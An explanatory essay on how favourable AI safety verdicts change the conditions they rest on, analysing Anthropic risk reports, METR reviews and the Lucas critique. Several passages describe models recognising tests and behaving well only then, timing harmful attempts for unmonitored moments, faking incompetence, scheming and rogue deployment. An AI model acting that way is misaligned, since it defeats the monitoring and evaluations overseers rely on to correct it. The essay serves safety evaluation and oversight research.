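# When declaring an AI system safe changes the conditions that made it safe

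## How a trusted safety verdict can undermine itself

A safety evaluation of an AI system is a structured attempt to find out what it can do, how it fails and what harm could follow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any systematic assessment, before or after release, of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. Some evaluations use a fixed set of questions or tasks, like an exam. In others, a "red team" acts as an attacker and tries to make the system misbehave. Companies and governments rely partly on the results to decide whether to release a model.

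A safety verdict is a published or internal conclusion that a system's risk is acceptable, and people then act on that conclusion. It may be one line in a release document or the end of a long safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A safety verdict for a stated use assumes certain deployment conditions, meaning who uses the system, how often, with what permissions and under what supervision. The same model can give very different results when these conditions change. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw. The model first succeeded on 5% of the cases. After another team built better supporting software around it, it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of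 them when allowed several attempts.

In that example outsiders changed the conditions, but a verdict can also change them by itself. Suppose a company tests a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own) while engineers read every command before it runs. The company finds few problems and declares the agent safe, so the engineers stop reading the commands. The evidence was sound, but it was gathered while engineers checked every command, and the verdict led them to stop. A safety verdict is reflexive when publishing it changes the conditions that its truth depends on.

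### Three ways a verdict changes the conditions

The most visible change is wider deployment. A system that looks safe goes to more people, who use it for more things. This increases its exposure, meaning the number of actions, sessions or miles in which a failure could occur. Bengio and colleagues note that the way a company makes a model available can substantially affect exposure, which is one reason for starting with a small group of users. An article by Masnick and Gellis (2026) on the news site Techdirt describes such a release. Anthropic first gave its Mythos models, which are good at finding security holes in software, to a set group of organisations that could use them to patch such holes. In June 2026 it offered Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra guardrails, to everyone else. An evaluator would have to account for changes in both the product and the audience.

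People also give a trusted system more autonomy, letting it do more before a person reviews or approves its work. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), a case study from a software company, reports that developers consistently began by approving each of the agent's actions and switched to autonomous mode as their confidence grew.

The developers at Zup were going by their own experience, not a published finding. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* is closer to a verdict. Anthropic compared manual review, where the user approves the coding agent's requests, with an automatic mode that lets the agent keep working. Auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested, and Anthropic made it the default on most of its plans. It also advertised that the agent could now work unattended for longer. The favourable test result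 led directly to more autonomy for the agent across a large number of users.

That is not necessarily a loss of safety. According to Anthropic, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, but a person who approves nearly all of them may not be much of a check, and an automatic check could well be better. It is still unclear whether a comparison made on the tasks people delegated before the change also holds for the longer tasks they delegate after it.

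The third change is less monitoring. Oversight means the human and automatic checks that can stop or detect a harmful action, and the catch rate is the share of harmful actions that these checks stop or detect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they oversee agents varies with trust, risk, task complexity and time pressure. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were in a rush. Of the survey respondents, 70.1% pay more attention when the work is important or risky. This is sensible, but it means that a safety verdict can reduce attention by lowering people's estimate of the risk.

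Organisations can also relax their oversight once a system is declared safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, or pursue hidden aims against its developer. One of the paper's objections is that testing the product gives no assurance about the company. A good score cannot guarantee that managers will maintain current oversight or resist economic incentives to weaken it.

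These changes tend to happen together. A developer who turns off approvals gives the agent more autonomy and removes a check at the same time. Researchers who study road safety and medicine call the general tendency risk compensation, in which people who believe they are better protected behave more riskily, offsetting part or all of the protection.

### Counting the harm that gets through

A short identity shows how the pieces combine:

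uncaught harmful actions = actions × chance that an action is harmful × (1 − catch rate)

The number of harmful actions that get past oversight each month is the number of actions the system performs (its exposure), multiplied by the share that are harmful on the tasks people give it, multiplied by the share of harmful actions that oversight misses. Suppose a system performs 1 million actions a month, 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and checks catch 80% of the harmful ones. The system produces 10 harmful actions a month, and 2 get through. The evaluators report this, the company judges the risk acceptable, and use of the system spreads.

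| | Before the verdict | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a month | 1 million | 10 million |
| Chance that an action is harmful | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harmful actions | 10 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% |
| Uncaught harmful actions | 2 | 60 |

The model is the same in both columns, yet the uncaught harm is thirty times larger. Exposure accounts for a factor of ten, and oversight for a factor of three. The oversight effect is easy to underestimate because the catch rate only halved, while the share that slips through tripled from 20% to 60%. The effect is sharper still where oversight is very good, since a fall in the catch rate from 99% to 98% doubles the uncaught harm.

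To keep the figure at 2 a month under the new conditions, the developer would need a model that acts harmfully once in 3 million actions instead of once in 100,000, and few safety improvements are that large.

The table may understate the number of uncaught harmful actions because it holds the middle term, the chance that an action is harmful, fixed. More autonomy often means longer tasks and broader permissions, which may raise that chance. If it doubled to 1 in 50,000, the uncaught total would be 120. The identity also doesn't measure severity. It counts a deleted test file and a deleted customer database as one harmful action each, so an evaluator who cares about the difference has to run the count separately for each class of harm.

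The identity holds by definition for any system, but the numbers that go into it are uncertain, especially whether they reflect conditions before or after the verdict. The wording of the verdict also matters. "This model acts harmfully about once in 100,000 actions" is true in both columns, while "Fewer than five harmful actions a month will get past our checks" is true in the first column and badly false in the second. The monthly claim is closer to what a person deciding on a release wants to know, but it is also the one that a favourable reception can make false.

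### Three problems that look similar

Systems fail after release for many reasons, and the remedies differ.

One reason a safety verdict can stop holding is out-of-distribution failure, in which a system stops working as intended when it faces inputs, environments or tasks that it did not encounter in training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a deployment may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. Conditions can change in these ways whether or not anyone published a verdict, as when new software appears, customers bring new problems or the seasons change. A reflexive verdict is itself one of the causes of the change, so an evaluator has some chance of anticipating it.

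In machine learning, the closely related field of performative prediction studies models whose predictions change what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect as a shift in the data in response to a model's deployment. In its simplest example, a navigation app names the fastest route after a concert, many drivers take it, and the route becomes congested. Similarly, the Lucas critique in economics holds that a pattern measured under one policy may not persist when the policy changes.

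A test from sociology helps to distinguish changes in user behavior caused by a safety verdict from ordinary drift. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) asks what would have happened if the people involved had believed something else. For a safety verdict, the test is whether users would have behaved the same way if the evaluators had reached the opposite conclusion or never released theirs. If so, the change is ordinary drift. In practice, the verdict often explains only part of the change, since people also learn to trust a system by using it.

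A second lookalike is evaluation awareness, where a model behaves differently because it can tell it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and temporarily ran cleaner. In the paper's example, a company thinks its coding assistant is equally likely to be sound or misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developer does not want, and runs 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time whether or not it was being tested, a clean record on all 1,000 brings the odds that the assistant is misaligned below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognised every test and behaved well in each would also pass, so the clean record would not be evidence that the assistant is sound, and the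 odds would stay even.

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This evaluation awareness is a serious worry, but it differs from the problem of a reflexive verdict. With evaluation awareness, the model behaves differently in testing and in use, so the safety verdict was unfounded from the start. A reflexive verdict can go wrong even when the model behaves identically in both, because the verdict changes how the people around it behave. Making tests indistinguishable from real use would solve only the first problem, and a system can have both.

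The last of the three is Goodhart's law, which Kehrenberg and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Their examples include bank customers who rearrange their finances to get a better result from a credit-scoring model, and a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict how well a student will do. The AI equivalent is a developer who trains a model to score well on a particular safety test without making it safer. Goodhart's law applies only when someone is trying to influence the measure. The concert-goers were not doing that, and neither are engineers who read a favourable evaluation and reasonably turn their attention elsewhere, so keeping the test questions secret, a standard defence against gaming, does not help in their case.

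### Warnings that make themselves look false

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of how beliefs can affect whether they come true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) defines such a prophecy as a false definition of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the false belief come true. In the paper's parable, set in 1932, a solvent bank fails because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. A footnote describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", now more often called "self-defeating", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents the prophecy from coming true.

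The favourable verdict in the table is self-defeating, and many good warnings are too. Suppose the evaluators had foreseen the second column and announced that 60 harmful actions a month would get through if use grew tenfold and supervision slackened. The company is alarmed, so it holds use at 1 million actions and keeps its reviewers at work, and two harmful actions get through. Anyone who compares the forecast of 60 with the outcome of 2 will conclude that the evaluators were alarmists, although they were right about what would have happened without the company's response.

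Schools and hospitals regularly act on predictions in ways that make those predictions wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then spend resources helping them. When one of these students graduates, the school has succeeded, but the prediction counts as an error by the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the same observation about medical predictions, since a timely warning is meant to prevent the condition. Warnings about AI agents can work this way on a small scale. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about them.

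A favourable verdict can also help to make itself true. Merton's bank was sound as long as its depositors believed it was, so a credible statement of solvency would have helped to keep it solvent. An AI system could become safer in a similar way if a favourable verdict brought in users who reported faults that the developer then fixed. But the comparison with banks is weak, because users' trust in an AI agent tends to remove the checks that were limiting its failures.

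Biggs adds to Merton's definition the requirement that at least some of the people involved mistake the cause. The depositors do not see that their own withdrawals caused the bank to fail. People can easily make the same mistake about a safety record. A team supervises a new agent closely for six months, nothing bad happens, and the team credits the agent. But the supervision may be partly responsible, in which case the clean record is a poor reason to end it.

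A safety verdict can remain accurate after it is published, because some verdicts barely alter behaviour and an evaluator who can estimate the response can allow for it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern's view of economic forecasts therefore goes too far if applied to safety verdicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that he thought any economic forecast published with authority and reach would influence the activity it was meant to forecast, and so invalidate itself.

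### Doing good and staying true

A verdict that leads to wider use can still do good, even if it stops being true. In the earlier example, where the system lets 60 harmful actions a month through, suppose the 9 million additional actions replace work by people who made 20 equally harmful mistakes per million actions. Wider use then removes 180 harmful mistakes a month and adds 58, a net reduction of 122, even though the statement that fewer than five a month would get through is false.

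Some philosophers make the much stronger claim that safety measures can do net harm. *AI Safety* (2024) compares a developer to someone who hands chalk to a climber. The chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and her eventual fall is worse. The conclusion follows if failure is inevitable, if it does more damage the more powerful the system has become, and if safety measures only postpone it. These are demanding assumptions. The first rules out preventing the failure altogether, which most people working on safety hope to do.

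Whether a verdict remains true once people act on it is a narrower question, and we can answer it without those assumptions. It matters even when wider use is clearly worthwhile. A company might decide that the benefits outweigh 60 uncaught harmful actions a month and go ahead. But a company that has only the old evaluation is weighing the benefits in the second column against the harms in the first.

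## Listing the conditions a safety verdict depends on

Before evaluators can tell whether a safety verdict will still hold once it is published, they have to find the assumptions behind it. Published verdicts rarely list these in one place. A developer may state an assumption about use outright, mention it in passing while describing who has access, or leave out a danger because nobody can currently use the system in the way that would create it.

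A reviewer can find most of these premises by asking, for each sentence that supports the verdict, what people could do next month with exactly the same model that would make it false. "The model deleted no customer data in 1,000 test runs" will stay true because it describes the past. "The model has no access to customer data" would become false if an engineer granted access, so it goes on the list. For premises about the model itself, such as "it cannot do this kind of task", the reviewer also needs to ask whether the next version would change them.

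For each premise, the evaluator then records four things: its present value, the evidence for that value, which role can change the premise, and whether a favourable verdict would give the person in that role a reason to change it. The value is dated and recorded as a number where possible, or as "unknown" if the evaluator doesn't know it. The evidence could be a log, a test, a written policy or somebody's impression. Only the fourth entry separates the reflexive part of the problem, where the verdict itself prompts the change, from ordinary drift.

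### Four verdicts from Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports are useful for practice because the company has produced several and explained its reasoning at length. A risk report is a laboratory's periodic assessment of the risk from its models and the measures that limit that risk. The most relevant part here covers misalignment, specifically the danger that a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

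In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) judged this risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible" for the model Claude Opus 4. The report comes close to listing the conditions that verdict depends on. Anthropic relied on the model's limited capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security measures that Anthropic described as incomplete. It wrote that substantially weakening any one of these could increase the risk substantially.

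One premise about use is easy to miss because it appears in a passage on whether Opus 4 might be faking incompetence. Anthropic thought this unlikely, partly because the model would have little to gain. Its unreliability had "a major negative impact on how widely we use Opus 4". Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, so people gave it less to do. A more reliable successor would lose the protection of both low capability and low exposure, even if nobody decided to increase its exposure.

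Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating and dealt with use more directly. It described two extremes. Serious harm would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it. Serious harm would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight, as senior employees do. Opus 4.6 was somewhere in between, since Anthropic used it for research, model training and security both with and without a human operator. The rating depends on how much of the work was done each way, and "with and without" is not a value that anyone can track. Anthropic expected outside users to include major governments and rival AI developers but wrote that it knew less about how outsiders used the model, so the entry for outside use should be "partly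 unknown".

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model, and put the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Only selected customers had access, so Anthropic excluded dangers from outside use from the assessment. The April list of pathways to serious harm omitted sabotage inside other AI developers and inside governments, both of which had been on the February list. This was reasonable for a limited release, but it meant the verdict depended on the release staying limited. The April verdict did not cover the general release of Fable 5 in June, although someone who remembered only "very low" could easily have assumed it did.

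Anthropic reported in the same document that people used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model. Its description of the most autonomous kind of use had also become vaguer. In February, it said serious harm would be "highly plausible" under very little oversight, but in April it said only that the impact of concern would be "higher". An evaluator comparing successive reports should note edits like this, because a vaguer condition makes it harder to tell when use no longer meets it.

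Corrections deserve the same attention. Three days after publication, Anthropic amended the *Alignment Risk Update* to clarify that red-teaming had covered only one key component of the system that monitors training. The premise is unchanged, but there is less evidence for it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes the situation as of 15 July 2026, when the company's most capable models were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and did not plan to release Model 2. A reader who had not seen the earlier ratings might not realize that "low" was an increase.

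### Outside use and monitored use

Anthropic divided the August argument into eight numbered claims, many with sub-claims, which makes the premises much easier to find. Claim 5.4 is that catastrophic harm from outside use is "unlikely compared with internal usage". It is based on the premise that outside use is probably smaller in volume and more cautious.

This premise had to be true for Model 2, because nobody outside Anthropic had the model. For Mythos 5, it depended on which customers Anthropic gave access to and how they chose to use the model. It may well have been correct in July, since Anthropic's staff use its models heavily and few customers could give an agent comparable access to the systems used to build and test advanced AI.

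A favourable verdict leads to wider release, which increases the volume of use. It also leads customers to trust the model, which gives them less reason to be cautious with it. Anthropic has encouraged customers to be less cautious by making auto mode the default in its coding agent.

The claim is also a comparison, so it can remain true even as the harm grows. Suppose staff run 10 million actions a month and outsiders run 4 million, with the same danger per action. If both grow tenfold, outside use still causes less harm than internal use, but it causes ten times as much harm as before. Somebody deciding on a release needs to know the absolute amount of harm.

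Claim 5.1 concerns harm from internal use that people could still reverse. Anthropic's argument has four steps. A model inclined to cause harm would probably try many times, many of those attempts would land where monitoring can see them, the monitoring would probably detect at least one, and staff would then probably limit the damage. The first three steps fit a short formula, if each attempt is independent of the others:

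chance of detecting at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − share of attempts monitored × chance of detecting a monitored attempt)^number of attempts

Anthropic's report does not supply the following numbers, which are only for illustration. Suppose monitoring detects half of the attempts that it covers.

| Number of attempts | 80% of attempts monitored | 20% of attempts monitored |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% |
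| 3 | 78% | 27% |

If a model makes many attempts, coverage can shrink a long way before the argument fails. If it makes only three, the same loss of coverage means that a model that would probably have been caught will probably go undetected. Anthropic addresses irreversible harm under a separate claim, and it had already conceded in the pilot that its evidence was less reassuring about harm from one-off actions.

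Independence is also a strong assumption, because a model that could tell when its work was monitored would tend to make its attempts when it wasn't. In one of the pilot's tests, Opus 4 did extremely poorly at choosing when to act under conditions like real, intermittent monitoring, but it was "somewhat competent" when the difference between monitored and unmonitored work was obvious. The argument about repeated attempts therefore depends on Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. The list should record when one premise depends on another, since a single change could make both false.

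The monitored share is probably the term in the formula that trust affects most. A team that trusts an agent connects it to new tools and gives it new kinds of work, and the monitoring then has to be extended to cover them. If that takes a few months, the share falls in the meantime, even though nobody has switched off any monitoring.

Sometimes a developer publishes a safety verdict that rests on a premise that is already false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights the August report's disclosure that Anthropic had handled these chats over eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Such misuse is a different danger from misalignment, but it poses the same difficulty for an evaluator. In February, Anthropic had listed real-time filters among its main protections against it, so anyone listing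 the verdict's conditions from policy documents would have recorded the filters as on. Somebody had to check the traffic itself to find the gap.

### Why the main reason for a low rating matters

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, has reviewed several of these verdicts. It has mostly agreed with the ratings but been less satisfied with the arguments for them.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk from Opus 4 was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. In the full review, METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the model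 had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents.

Those weeks count as evidence, and they also add a condition to the list. The clean record applies to the tasks people used Opus 4.6 for and the supervision they thought necessary at the time.

The most important review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came in October and gave METR's best guess that the August rating of "low" was correct. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's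 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is better evidence about the quality of the argument than about the state of Anthropic's defences.

Anthropic and METR could both rate the risk "low" for different reasons, and a manager should act differently depending on whose reason is right. If monitoring keeps the risk low, relaxing it after a good verdict removes the main protection. If limited capability keeps the risk low, relaxing monitoring is less risky for now, but the danger comes with the next model. A favourable verdict does not make an existing model more capable, but a single training run can make the assumption of limited capability false. The July rating would then be of little use to the company in deciding how much freedom to give the successor.

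Good alignment training would be the most reassuring explanation for a system's safety, because a model that isn't inclined to cause harm is also safer under weak supervision. But the evidence for it is the weakest, given METR's concern about models that recognise when they are being tested.

Better supporting software can make an unchanged model far more capable, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo, and users who trust a model have more reason to build such software. An evaluator who writes "limited capability" should therefore add "with these tools, on tasks of this length", and treat the tools and the task length as conditions that people can change.

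METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI might make AI research dangerously fast, help with the evidence column. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own "very low" rating. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rating can be right even if the argument for it is poor, but people who act on the verdict rely on the argument to know when the rating will stop being right.

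Outsiders can check only some of this evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That may be a fair reason, but the evidence column still needs to note who has seen the evidence. An entry such as "seen by METR but not by the public" is enough.

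### Premises about the organisation

Google DeepMind's nearest counterpart to these reports is its safety case for the claim that a model can't scheme. The case uses tests of whether the model can get around oversight and whether it understands its situation well enough to plan. Google DeepMind argues that a model that does badly on these tests almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming. As in METR's reading of the Anthropic report, the conclusion depends mostly on the model's limited capability.

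Whether a model can get around oversight depends on how good the oversight is. A model that can't get past today's checks might do so after the company halves the number of reviewers. This is why the external reviewers' objection that testing a product provides no assurance about the company behind it matters in practice. The list has to include the condition "The company will keep its current checks", and a test score can't serve as evidence for it. Better evidence would be a budget, a named person with authority to stop a launch, or a record of what managers did the last time a check threatened a deadline.

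METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an outside assessment covering OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. It was a pilot study of "rogue deployment", roughly the danger that AI agents start operating without their developer's knowledge or permission. METR studied agents that the four companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March, and the findings depend on both the internal setting and the dates. A company controls far more of the conditions in its own offices than at a customer's, so a reassuring result from internal use would be weak evidence about the safety of public release. An advantage of an outside study is that the assessor can put the same questions to each company, whereas a company writing about itself chooses its own.

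Such common questions are badly needed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or refute, and that methods for measuring the danger remain unsettled. Anthropic numbers its claims, which gives them some structure, but outsiders still cannot verify them because they cannot show that a verdict such as "somewhat likely to be mitigated" is wrong.

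### Would a duty to declare assumptions have helped?

Barnett and Thiergart propose a remedy that seems well suited to this problem. Regulators would require developers to declare and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations. Developers would have to halt development if the evaluations showed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate. The assumptions Barnett and Thiergart emphasise include that the developer has considered all the important threats, that test tasks are good stand-ins for real ones, and that testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

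This would have helped with Anthropic's premise about outside use. Anthropic had already declared that premise voluntarily, but a duty to justify it would have put pressure on the company to give figures for volume and permissions, or to explain to a regulator why it could not. The decision to leave outside use out of the April assessment would also have come up, as a limit on the threats considered.

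Listing the conditions would probably not have exposed the missing bioweapon filters. A developer can declare only the assumptions it knows it is making, and Anthropic could have declared in good faith that its filters were on. A regulator would have needed somebody to sample the traffic to find out that they were missing.

The proposal also does not account for verdicts that change the conditions they depend on. An assumption can be well justified when a developer declares it and fail three months later because customers believed the verdict. Asking whether the assumption is justified would not reveal this risk, so the developer would also need to ask who could change the assumed condition and whether the verdict would give them a reason to. This would add perhaps a page to a 186-page document.

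The halting rule is harder to accept as it stands. Read strictly, it would have required development to stop when METR found that the February section on automated research did not support its conclusion, even though METR later judged the risk from more capable models to be low. It could also lead companies to declare as few assumptions as possible. Requiring companies to declare their assumptions, and letting an outside reviewer add any they missed, would keep most of the benefit without the halting rule.

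### A filled-in example

The table below applies the method to Anthropic's August 2026 misalignment verdict. Its values are as of mid-July, and the last column is an outsider's estimate, which people inside the company could improve. The rows to investigate first are those where a favourable verdict would make the premise less likely to hold and there is little evidence. Here, those rows are outside use, the monitored share and the company's willingness to keep its checks.

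| Premise | Present value | Evidence | Who can change it | Would a favourable verdict weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models cannot reliably cause and hide serious harm | Strong covert capabilities "unlikely" | Anthropic's tests; Jurkovic and colleagues also rely mainly on limited capability | Anthropic, with a new model; users, with better tools | Only indirectly, if trust leads users to build better tools |
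| Model 2 stays inside the company | No release planned | Anthropic's own statement | Anthropic's leadership | Yes, a low rating makes release easier to defend |
| Outside use is smaller and more cautious than internal use | Probably true | Anthropic's judgement; it admitted in February to knowing less about outside use | Anthropic, through access and default settings; customers | Yes, on both volume and caution |
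| Many harmful attempts land where monitoring sees them | Probably true for repeated attempts | Anthropic's tests of its monitoring, which Jurkovic and colleagues think is weaker than it looks | Teams that give agents new work; staff who extend the monitoring | Yes, if new uses spread faster than coverage |
| Staff act on a warning in time | Probably true for reversible harm | Past incidents and drills, where records exist | Managers who set staffing and priorities | Yes, if warnings come to seem like false alarms |
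| The company keeps its present checks | In place in July | Budgets, formal authority and past conduct; model tests cannot show it | Senior managers | Yes, because checks cost time and money |

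## Deciding which test results survive a change in use

Once evaluators know which conditions a verdict may change, they have to decide which of their measurements would change too. Some measurements describe only the system, but others also depend on the people around it and can go out of date as soon as those people behave differently. Economists ran into this problem with forecasting models about fifty years ago, and bank regulators may have run into it with models of financial risk in the 1990s.

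### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, economists were using large statistical models built from past data to predict the effects of changes in government policy. The economist Robert Lucas attacked this practice in a 1976 paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. He accepted that the models forecast the next few quarters well, but argued that they could provide "no useful information" about the consequences of different policies.

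The equations in such a model summarise how people decide what to spend, invest and produce. Those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so if the government changes its policy, the decisions change, and the equations change with them. A model that fits twenty years of data very well can still fail under a new policy, because nobody in those years was living under it.

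One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The standard method estimated its effect as if companies expected every tax change to be permanent. But a government fighting a recession offers the credit temporarily, and a company that expects it to end soon has a reason to buy now. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times the standard estimate. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower that figure somewhat.

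In that case the policy was more powerful than the model implied, but in the best-known case, the Phillips curve, it was less powerful. The Phillips curve is the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high, which seems to let governments reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. The economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that this trade-off would not last, and according to Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), their argument motivated the critique.

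A simple equation with invented numbers shows why the trade disappears:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

When inflation is what people expected, unemployment is 6%. Each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a percentage point, because businesses see the price of their own product rise, mistake this for stronger demand and hire more people.

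Suppose that inflation has moved between 0% and 4% for twenty years and people have always expected 2%. An economist who plots unemployment against inflation finds that the data fit the line unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation. The government concludes that 4% inflation brings 5% unemployment, and decides to hold inflation at 4%.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment predicted from the line | Actual unemployment |
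|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Year 1 | 4% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Year 2 | 4% | 3% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Year 3 | 4% | 4% | 5% | 6% |

By the third year the country has higher inflation and no fewer people out of work. If the government then brings inflation back down to 2% while people still expect 4%, unemployment rises to 7%.

The prediction was exactly right in the first year, so a one-year trial would have confirmed it. Lucas noticed a similar pattern in the inflation of his own time, when the models roughly forecast the early phase but missed the later shift in the curve. An AI company that widens use and sees no trouble for a month may still be in year 1 of the table, before its users' habits change.

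### What Lucas wanted to measure

Lucas wanted economists to look for quantities that do not depend on the policy, and to estimate how the others vary with it. The 7 in the fitted line depends on policy, because it is 6 plus half of the 2% that people used to expect. Lucas's own model gives a reason to think the 0.5 might depend on policy too, though this is less obvious.

In his model, a supplier sees one price rise and has to guess how much of the rise is general inflation and how much is real demand for the product. The strength of the supplier's response depends on this fraction:

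variance of relative prices ÷ (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is a half. If erratic policy triples the variance of the general price level, the fraction falls to a quarter. Suppliers then respond half as strongly to the same surprise, and the 0.5 in the equation becomes 0.25. But how readily people can shift work and production from one period to another depends on technology and tastes, and Lucas expected it to stay reasonably steady. Economists call such quantities "deep" parameters.

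He also thought that people's responses would be easier to forecast if governments followed clear rules and announced changes to them. When a government makes a string of unexplained decisions, people learn about them slowly and unevenly, so nobody can predict how they will react. An AI company could apply this by stating before testing what it will change if the results are good.

### How much the critique matters in practice

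Few economists dispute the logic of the Lucas critique, but several have doubted its importance. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical support for the critique among them. They also pointed to numerous studies that counted against it, including their own example of the demand for money in Britain. However, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) observed that economists had put relatively little effort into testing the critique's importance, which makes the lack of support weaker evidence against it.

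Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to measure the effect directly. He simulated economies in which people look ahead and know the central bank's policy, so Lucas's argument applies by construction. After 30 simulated years, the bank changed its policy by about as much as economists think the US Federal Reserve did around 1980, and the simulation ran for another 30 years. Rudebusch then fitted a model that ignores expectations and tested whether its coefficients had changed.

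The coefficients had changed, but only modestly, so the weakness of the test was not the whole reason it rarely detected the change. The test he used gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Here, it typically detected a change in 6% of runs, and in at most 15.8% in any version of the main experiment. When he made the economy more than twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45%.

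*The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (Surico and Lubik, 2010) ran a similar simulation and found that the policy shift did change the coefficients. One likely reason for the disagreement with Rudebusch is how each study treated the Federal Reserve's earlier response to inflation. Some estimates suggest that in the 1960s and 1970s the Fed raised interest rates by less than one point for each extra point of inflation, which can make an economy unstable. Surico and Lubik kept this weak response. Rudebusch's method needed a stable economy, so he raised those estimates to 1.1 and raised the later ones to preserve the gap.

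Looking for deep parameters does not reliably show which results will survive either. Rudebusch lists several models that economists based on such parameters to escape the Lucas critique, but which then failed stability tests.

An evaluator therefore can't discard a result just because it depends on human behaviour. Rudebusch says such a result might hold up because the policy changed very little or because the result isn't very sensitive to the change. Someone has to measure both the size of the change and the result's sensitivity to it. He also warns that a model that survived past policy shifts may be unsuitable for judging shifts outside historical experience. A tenfold increase in use, or the end of human approval for each action, may well be outside any AI company's experience.

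### When every bank uses the same risk model

Bank risk models are a closer precedent for AI evaluation, because banks use the models' output to decide how much risk to take. The standard measure is value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. The figure doesn't show how large the losses on those days could be.

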